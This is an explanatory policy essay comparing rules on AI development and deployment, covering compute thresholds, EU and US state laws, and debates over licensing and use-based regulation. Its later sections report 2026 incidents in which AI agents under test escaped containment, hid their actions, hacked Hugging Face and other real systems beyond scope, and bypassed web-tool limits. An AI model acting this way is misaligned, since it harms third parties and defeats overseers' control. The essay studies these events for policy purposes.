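# Regulating AI development and regulating AI deployment: why development rules are harder, and how far they can go

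## What development rules and deployment rules cover

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence at two stages, development and deployment. Development is everything a company does before releasing a model, including gathering chips and data, training and testing the model, and using it internally. Deployment covers making the model available to people outside the company and what those people do with it. Deployment rules resemble ordinary product law, which governs what a firm may sell, to whom, and who pays when the product does damage. Development rules cover earlier work that outsiders mostly cannot see. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

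The same few kinds of rule come up at every point in development and deployment. A reporting duty requires a company to give certain information to a regulator or the public. A safety standard prescribes how to do the work, for instance how to guard a model against theft. A licensing requirement bars an activity until a government body approves it. A cap limits an activity, for instance by setting a maximum amount of computation for training, and a ban forbids it. Liability makes somebody pay for harm after it has happened.

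### From chips to users

Suppose a company wants to train a language model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments).

It starts by buying or renting chips, and rules at this stage mostly bind its suppliers, of which there are very few. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide to the actors a law can target, put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 percent. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since late 2022. A government can also make the owners of large computing clusters report them, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did until his successor rescinded it, or make cloud companies check who their customers are. These rules don't target particular models, and a chip restriction limits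 climate research as much as weapons work.

Other rules cover data. Illinois requires companies, including data suppliers, to get consent before they collect biometric data such as face scans. The European Union's AI Act requires model developers to publish a summary of their training data.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model through its enormous stock of text and other data while the training procedure adjusts the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Nearly every kind of rule could apply to the developer at this stage. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how licences might be divided. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre,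 and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The cloud company could also refuse any very large training run until the customer showed government approval, an idea that Curl and Rozenshtein called "speculative" in March 2026. Bans can be much narrower. For example, a Tennessee bill from the 2026 session would make it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support.

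Pretraining produces a broad base model that is not yet much use as a product. In post-training, the developer trains it further, on worked examples or by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones), then tests it and trains it again. A safety standard at this stage might require training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Rules can also apply to firms other than the original developer, because some fine-tune models they did not build. Under the EU's AI Act, such a firm can take on a developer's duties. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argued that this should happen only when the change significantly alters the model's risks, since otherwise ordinary businesses would inherit obligations meant for the builders of frontier models. California's vetoed 2024 bill instead set a threshold of 10 million dollars spent on fine-tuning.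 That threshold is easy to apply, but as Hacker and his co-authors pointed out, it misses firms that change a model's risks without spending much.

Before releasing a model, and sometimes without ever releasing it, the company uses it internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and treat it as separate from both building a model and releasing it. In terms of what a government can regulate, it belongs with development, because a rule that begins at release does not cover it. Only the developer could comply with a rule on internal deployment. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

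A developer can release a model through a website, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or as open weights, which anyone can download and run. At this point a government can require the developer to publish a report or get a licence, or it can forbid the release. After release, duties extend to the hospitals, banks, employers and app makers that build on the model, and finally to individual users. Illinois, for example, has banned AI therapy chatbots. Agencies that already police medical devices or hiring can often apply their existing powers. Injured people can sue, and they may sue the developer as well as the firm that ran the application, so the prospect of liability can influence training decisions years earlier without requiring anyone to get permission to train.

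### Which rules are far-reaching

A development rule is far-reaching if it lets a government forbid, delay or cap the development of a model. Examples include training licences, caps on training and training bans. Requirements to report or publish information are not far-reaching in this sense, no matter how early they apply.

In the EU, development rules can apply before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the size of a large training run before they begin it. If the estimate crosses the legal threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be well before training ends. This is clearly a rule on development, but the developer does not have to wait for approval before it trains. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, and these duties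 amount to a safety standard. Safety standards are hard to classify under the definition, because one that requires locked server rooms only adds to the developer's costs, while one that no developer can yet meet would work as a ban.

The American state laws are more clearly about disclosure. California's SB 53 covers a developer from the moment it begins training a large enough model, but it mainly requires published safety plans, reports and truthful statements. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch". New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, likewise requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

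Pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, are harder to classify. They resemble development rules because they happen during development, often on the developer's own premises. But the model already exists when the test begins, and a company that fails loses permission to release it. The company has already spent its training budget and still holds the parameters, and its staff can go on using the model unless some other rule forbids it. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has this gap. As Kwon and Casper explain, the bill would prohibit deployment by developers that do not comply, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not apply to a model that never leaves that custody.

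There are still good reasons to test a model before deployment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by Chinese and foreign experts, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities at that stage where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Releasing a model's weights openly is the clearest example, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

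Evaluations can also be part of a far-reaching rule. Smith proposed making a licence to train depend on regular tests during training, so a bad result could stop a run partway through. Smith also described a licence that a company would need only to release a model, but that the government could refuse because of how the model was trained. Although this is formally a deployment rule, it would also affect development, because a company would have to organise its training around it from the start.

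### Counting training compute

A law aimed at frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone knows what they can do. Legislators in Europe and the United States have relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties begin.

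For many large language models the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from how training works. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For the imaginary company's model:

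6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. This model used nine times that much. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and New York's final RAISE Act follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The model therefore has the heavier duties in Europe but, for now, falls outside both state laws.

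The model could still cross the Californian line after pretraining. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation, includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in the total. If the company uses a little over 10²⁵ further operations on post-training, about a ninth of what pretraining took, the model will exceed the limit.

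The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

This estimate multiplies the number of chips (N), the seconds they run (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the share of that speed they achieve (U). One of the Commission's worked examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about six weeks to train the imaginary model. A regulator who knows what hardware a company has rented, and for how long, can therefore roughly check what the company reports.

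The computation figure is only a rough estimate, though, and developers have to decide what to count. Under the guidelines, they should include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples they discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error. For this model, that allows anything from 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 11.7 × 10²⁵, a range that is well above the European threshold but spans the American one.

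Compute is also a stand-in for what legislators care about. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and lets a developer argue that a model above the compute threshold is not among the most advanced. The World Internet Conference report instead defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. That avoids the proxy but requires someone to measure capability, which a developer cannot do before training the model.

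### Why the boundary has blurred

Kwon and Casper trace much of the difficulty to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes a product and then sells it. Frontier models don't fit that sequence well. A company can fine-tune an internal model every day on its own code, connect it to new tools and split it into several versions without a launch date. Staff may gradually move from trying a model out to relying on it, so no single day counts as the day of deployment. Even after release, developers keep training a model in response to what they learn from users.

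The Commission treats all of this as part of one model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run and includes anything the same developer does to the model later, before or after release. This stops a company from shedding its duties by renaming an update, but it leaves open when a regulator should look at the model again. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's Act, a reassessment often depends on the developer's own judgement that something material has changed. California's law has a similar gap. It requires large developers to explain how they review risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define "extensively".

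There are three main positions on where along this path the law should intervene. People who would regulate only use argue that harm depends on who uses a model and for what, so the law should govern applications and conduct and leave training alone. Those who would control development now, as Smith's licensing proposal would, argue that some dangers arise before release, such as the theft of a powerful model from a badly secured data centre, so governments need the power to set conditions on training or stop it. A third group would build evaluations and reporting first, because they think governments cannot yet judge which training to forbid. In their view, governments need reliable tests and mandatory disclosure before deciding whether to go further.

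## The case for regulating use and leaving development alone

People who want the law to govern only the use of AI usually start from how the law treats other tools. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compared AI models with computers, pens and paper, which anyone may make without guaranteeing that nobody will misuse them. Howard headed the argument "Regulate usage, not development". It was a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for the most advanced models, and many of that paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Since then a policy specialist at a venture capital firm, a former government scientist and two computer scientists have defended similar positions. They don't all want the same laws, and some want much more oversight than Howard's heading suggests.

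### Tools, protocols and existing law

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) argued from history. Perault wrote that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is still responsible for it. Likewise, a person who attacks a neighbour with a hammer is responsible for the attack, and lawmakers don't write a separate code for hammer factories. According to Perault, the internet developed the same way. Congress imposed no duties on the developers of TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, or of the protocols for websites and email. Developers could build freely on all of them, and anyone who used them to break the law was liable.

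Perault argues that most of the harms people fear from AI are already illegal. Laws against fraud, deceptive trade practices and civil rights violations have no exception for AI, and a rule about training would not change whether a fraudster is guilty. Perault therefore wants governments to focus on enforcement, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training and helping agencies share information. Perault would accept new laws if they addressed a demonstrated risk and their benefits outweighed their drawbacks, including any harm to competition. Competition matters a great deal in the argument because a large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance and a startup can't, so rules on building models would protect the biggest developers from new rivals.

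Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this debate because it invests in technology startups, including AI companies, and rules that make models more expensive to build could reduce the value of those holdings. (The firm's standard notice attributes such posts to their authors and not to the firm.) *The Little Tech Agenda*, by the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), had already called "bad government policies" the greatest threat to startups. But the founders' interests are not all on the side of small companies, since Marc Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, as *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) points out. These interests don't make Perault wrong, but they are a reason to check the claim about startups against the laws that legislators have proposed.

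The claim depends mostly on the threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms build them. California's vetoed 2024 bill, in its amended form, covered a model only if the computation to train it cost at least 100 million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own sample text would cover companies that spend more than a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. Companies that can spend that much can also afford lawyers. Perault's objection is stronger against a threshold that stays fixed while training gets cheaper, and stronger still against licensing. As Howard argued, a newcomer hoping to match the best existing models would need permission to try from a board that the established companies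 would have every reason to capture.

Hammers and TCP/IP are incomplete examples, because American law does regulate how some things are made. A drug company must notify the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new compound on people, and the agency can stop the trial. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and production before airlines fly it. Laboratories must register with the government before they keep anthrax or Ebola virus. These activities differ from making hammers in ways that seem relevant to AI, because a virus can escape from a laboratory by accident and a passenger can't inspect a wing. The comparison with tools is therefore a weak argument against regulating development until someone shows whether training a model is more like making a hammer or like one of these regulated activities.

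Even if AI development resembles drug development, a government could not copy the drug rules unchanged. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that drug regulation applies to each product, which suits an industry whose methods are slow and change little from year to year. AI developers change their methods constantly and keep changing their products after selling them.

The internet is also a disputed precedent. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) blamed the lack of rules for the concentration and secrecy of the online markets that AI companies now depend on for data, computing and customers. They compared relying on laws written for other industries to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, described an earlier American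 attempt to control a digital technology itself in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Although the episode contradicts Perault's account of past government policy, it supports his view of what governments should do.

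### Koonin's three constraints

A different defence grants that controlling development might be desirable but argues that governments can't do it. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026), a former US Under Secretary for Science, accepts that rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending, medicine and policing are feasible and says they are already under way in Europe and the American states. But Koonin argues that it is a mistake to treat "regulate AI" as one project, because the success of use rules then makes control of development look more practical than it is. Koonin gives three reasons why controlling development is impractical.

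Koonin argues that AI development is harder to verify than nuclear weapons development. Inspectors have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but Koonin says this depended on physical evidence, because a bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium and large plants that satellites can find. AI development, Koonin argues, leaves no such evidence. A data centre for advertising looks much like one for training language models, the methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model's parameters in seconds. Even biological weapons are easier to trace, since companies that synthesise DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin concludes that a government can hold developers within its own borders to account but can't restrain development worldwide.

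The premise that AI development leaves little evidence for inspectors fits modest models better than frontier ones. Koonin wrote that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice", and gave the example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented chips, which would look like weather forecasting. By the European Commission's approximation, training that model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of California's threshold. A frontier run needs far more chips, which come from very few suppliers, so inspectors would at least have something to look for. Koonin is more convincing about what happens after training, because a copied model needs nothing like a reactor or uranium mine that inspectors could find.

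Koonin argues that states act out of national self-interest, keeping agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and abandoning them when it requires a lot, as many did with their promises on greenhouse gases. Restraint in AI would require a very large sacrifice, because a country that held back would give up military and intelligence advantages as well as income. Outsiders could also observe compliance in open societies but could not check it in closed ones. On this view, a treaty would therefore restrict democracies while leaving the governments that worry them most free to continue.

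If the premises are right, this is a strong argument against a comprehensive treaty. It is weaker against a domestic rule meant to stop a domestic company from causing an accident, because such a rule can do some good even if no other country follows. Rivalry can also be a reason for regulation. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) described competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each presses ahead because a rival might win if it paused. Companies can't easily escape that on their own, but a government can bind all the firms under its jurisdiction. Koonin also acknowledged that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, had examined the record of nuclear arms control and favoured a US-China détente built on AI arms control.

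The remaining constraint is political. Nuclear weapons have one main use, mass destruction, so most countries gave up little by forgoing them. But the research that produces dangerous AI also produces better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and more accurate weather forecasts. Oncologists, farmers and software developers would lose something from a halt, and Koonin inferred that no administration could sustain one for long.

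But a limit on the largest training runs would not take away a hospital's existing diagnostic software. Patients would instead lose whatever the next generation of models would have added, and those losses are harder to see or lobby about. Koonin anticipated another objection, that public hostility to AI might sustain restrictions, and replied that Americans mostly object to how companies and agencies use AI, not to the country's place at the frontier. Polling gives some reason to doubt that reply. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national surveys in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though wanting a slower pace is not the same as supporting a particular law.

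Koonin's recommendations are less hands-off than the argument suggests. Frontier developers in the United States would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety evaluations, incidents and red-teaming results (red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and make them available in confidence to a designated government body. Koonin also saw merit in supervision like that of bank examiners, including "the ability to require mitigations" before a problem becomes a public crisis. The government would pay to protect critical infrastructure, detect hostile AI systems, secure model parameters against theft, and research how models work internally. Internationally, Koonin favoured narrow agreements on a few dangerous applications, such as weapons that choose and kill their targets without real human control, the use of AI to design pathogens or poisons for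 war, and AI attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces.

So Koonin opposes control of development but not oversight of it. The records would cover models that nobody outside the company has used, so requiring them is in effect a development rule, and a power to order mitigations could delay a model if its developer did not know how to make the required change. Koonin also doubts that mandatory safety tests before release, which are a deployment rule, would work, because there are so many risks and people use models so flexibly. The paper warns that an AI company that disliked supervision could move abroad or publish its model openly, whereas a bank can't easily escape its supervisors because it needs a charter and access to the central bank. This warning also applies to the paper's own proposal, since a company could do the same to avoid keeping records, although it would have much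 less reason to.

### One model, countless uses

Koonin's constraints matter more if regulators can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they usually can't, because most of the danger isn't in the model. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To be sure that a model could not write phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any persuasive emails.

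A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and whether one of them is harmful often depends on facts that neither the model nor its developer has. Restrictions built into the model will then block legitimate work, or miss an attacker who splits a plan into innocent-looking requests, or both. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences should be at the points attackers target. Email filters can check links in messages, and suppliers can screen orders for the materials of a biological weapon. They judged the emphasis on use over development "appropriate", with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They did not oppose regulation in general, and a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, stressed that their case does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

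Legal scholars have reached a similar view for a different reason. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observed that software for screening tenants and software for screening job applicants raise similar fairness concerns, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model might screen tenants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computation used to train it, which reveal little about any particular harm. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be broad but shallow, and Wang and colleagues recommended that regulators look at use cases and their effects.

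Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licences to build powerful models would be ineffective and harmful. Malicious developers would ignore them, and as training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more data centres. Licensing would also leave the market with few suppliers, making it fragile, because a flaw in one widely used model becomes a flaw in every product built on it. They also argued that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the belief that AI threatens catastrophe is one such belief. In their 2026 essay on extraordinary intervention, they estimated that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They would focus instead on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, through measures such as security testing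 for schools, hospitals and power grids. They conceded that this requires many public bodies to act together and that the US federal government is not good at it. This is a serious weakness in their case, because resilience can replace controls only if the defences are built.

The argument from generality is strongest on misuse by people, the main subject of the 2024 essay. Even there, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions, such as having a model refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published that May, sensibly argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule against either kind is unhelpful.

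The argument is much weaker where the model itself misbehaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that if training has left a model with a tendency to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect the problem and may be its victims. It makes little sense to make users responsible for preventing a model from blackmailing them. The model's generality then becomes a reason to consider regulating development, since the same fault would appear in thousands of applications and only the developer is well placed to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about flaws spreading from one model to many products supports this as much as it supports having more suppliers.

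### Burdens on users, and models nobody has released

Ball and Ramakrishnan disputed the general assumption among supporters of use rules that such rules leave developers freer. Their example was a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required the developers, distributors and business users of AI systems to write risk management plans and impact assessments wherever a system made decisions that materially affected someone's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before using a language model to draft a job description, or before advertising the job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Proposals built on the same framework had appeared in at least a dozen states. Rules like these can deter firms from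 adopting AI, which leaves developers with fewer customers. Such rules also apply to far more businesses than a law aimed at five or ten frontier companies.

This is a good reply to the claim that use regulation is inherently light. It is a weaker reply to Perault, who wanted prosecutors to enforce existing law against people who cause harm, without adding paperwork for everyone who might. Both approaches count as regulating use, but for a small employer they have almost nothing in common.

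Neither of them deals well with a model that nobody has released. Howard argued that such a model poses no problem, because models are mathematical functions that cannot cause harm without being used, and so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. But developers run their models all the time to test them. If testing counts as use, some use takes place during development, and a law confined to released products will miss it. If testing doesn't count, then Howard is wrong that models must be used to cause harm, because MacCarthy and Beier recount that in the summer of 2026, unreleased models under test at OpenAI escaped their confinement and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

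Those incidents at least partly changed the minds of two of the position's most careful defenders. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still see the incidents chiefly as security failures, and still prefer defences against specific dangers to a general fear of rogue AI. But they now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, as a key way "to pace the frontier". Such standards would apply to the developer's conduct before release, so they are hard to describe as rules on use.

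MacCarthy and Beier also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make that clear. This would extend Perault's principle to unreleased models, since the law would punish the break-in without regulating the training. Current law may not be enough, because computer-crime statutes generally depend on what a person intended. By their account, the agents arrived at the break-in themselves while trying to pass a test, and the researchers' fault was weak containment. A clear liability rule would close that gap and give companies a reason to contain their models better. But victims would be compensated only after the damage, and only as far as the company could afford. That is tolerable for a hacked website, but much less so for the catastrophes that supporters of development controls have in mind.

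## The case for controlling development directly

People who want governments to control development think controls that start at release come too late. A company may hold a model for months before releasing it. During that time, a thief could copy the parameters, the model could damage somebody's systems during a test, or the company's researchers could use it to build a more capable successor. Even a strict release licence would not prevent these things. Some advocates want rules on security and internal use. Others want to stop the largest training runs, and a few argue that stopping them would be easier than regulating them.

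An internal model is worth stealing because it may be more capable than anything the company sells. Kwon and Casper list what proper protection would take, including computers with no internet connection, tight limits on who can use the model, staff monitoring, and hardware that keeps the parameters from leaving. These measures cost money and slow work down. The first company to get a powerful research model running gains an advantage that compounds, so each company has a reason to accept a greater risk of theft than the public would want. This argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on any known theft. It supports a security standard more directly than a cap or a ban, because good security protects models of any size.

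Models often run with fewer restrictions inside the company that develops them than outside it. Kwon and Casper note that developers commonly use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal research agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself) may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Some of these models never reach customers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that Anthropic meant to keep for internal use and that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then one of its strongest models. In the same assessment, Anthropic disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring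 them.

### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

One gap is that it is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which seems to include a developer running its own agents. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to speed up commercial AI development shouldn't qualify for the exemption, but the boundary is untested. This gives a company some room to reduce its duties by describing a system that helps write its successor as research, even though the system functions as an ordinary working tool.

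The laws also leave a gap in timing, because they are mostly written for stable products that can be assessed at intervals, while companies change their internal models continuously. A model assessed in January may have quite different abilities by March. If each change is minor by the company's own criteria, the company has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary.

The widest gap is in information. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and journalists learn about it regardless of what the company discloses. An internal model produces no such evidence. Under the federal bill, the government could demand code, training data and parameters from a covered developer, but it would first have to know that the developer had a covered model, and it would need similar powers to find that out. New York partly solves this by making large developers register and renew every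 two years, but registration identifies the companies, not the models they run internally. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data, and neither has a way to check them. In the EU, a developer must submit its detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures.

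Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. New York requires a report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. Both require one within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's law, unlike New York's, also protects certain employees who raise concerns.

Kwon and Casper describe several ways to close the gaps without endorsing any one. Legal duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work or runs it with reduced safeguards. That would fit the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the company's account of how it uses the model. Duties could instead begin once a model had used a set amount of inference-time compute, the computation spent on running it. That threshold is easier to verify but may not track danger. A government could also require continuous logs, send inspectors,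 or make executives personally liable for false statements. None of these measures would let a government forbid a training run. The gaps are therefore a good argument for regulating development, but a much weaker one for the far-reaching rules that many advocates of control want.

### The incidents of 2026

In the best-known case, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers. Defense One (2026) reported that hundreds of agents worked together to break out of their closed test environment and disguised what they were doing. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and the hack lasted several days.

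OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release". This is probably the most useful fact in the episode for advocates of development rules, because a law that took effect at release would never have applied to the model.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days for METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents were involved. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. Many had noted that hacking a real company was not part of their assignment. One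 wrote that such an exploit was "outside intended scope" but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's infrastructure on ethical grounds, but still used the access it had gained.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller incidents, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic argued that the models stuck to the exercise they had been given, didn't hide their actions, and sometimes tried to stop. But it also reported that when researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was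 real, Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack, even though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely.

A duty to report incidents within 72 hours or 15 days does little good if nobody has noticed the incident. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. In August it found the fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed. That incident dated from January, so for about seven months the company did not know that one of its models had broken into someone's system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

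In a separate case, the tester was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave Mythos 5 a simulated network and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The case doesn't fit the picture of careless companies and a careful state that advocates of control usually have. A rule on developers' test facilities would not have covered this test unless it also applied to government testers.

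On 9 October Anthropic published a further account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts that in one case a Claude model sent a local police department a message claiming that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

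That seems a fair description of the damage, but the settings matter more for policy. These cases occurred during tests and internal work, which rules on released products don't cover, and in the October cases the task was often nothing like hacking.

Both companies have changed their practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for internal evaluations. These changes suggest that a law could require tested containment, monitoring while the agents run, and a search of the records afterwards. A licensing board that had approved the training of OpenAI's prototype would not have prevented the Hugging Face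 attack unless it had also inspected the containment. The incidents show that somebody outside the company should have a say in how it tests and uses its models, but they are not enough to justify stopping training.

### Faster progress and redacted evidence

The further argument for controlling development directly is usually about speed. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, each model shortens the wait for the next, and the most important decisions could be made before a government hears of them. In the extreme case, which advocates call recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve their successors with little human help.

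Until recently the public evidence for this was mostly anecdote and company statements. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several standard economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had at least doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

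METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The measurement relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

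The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

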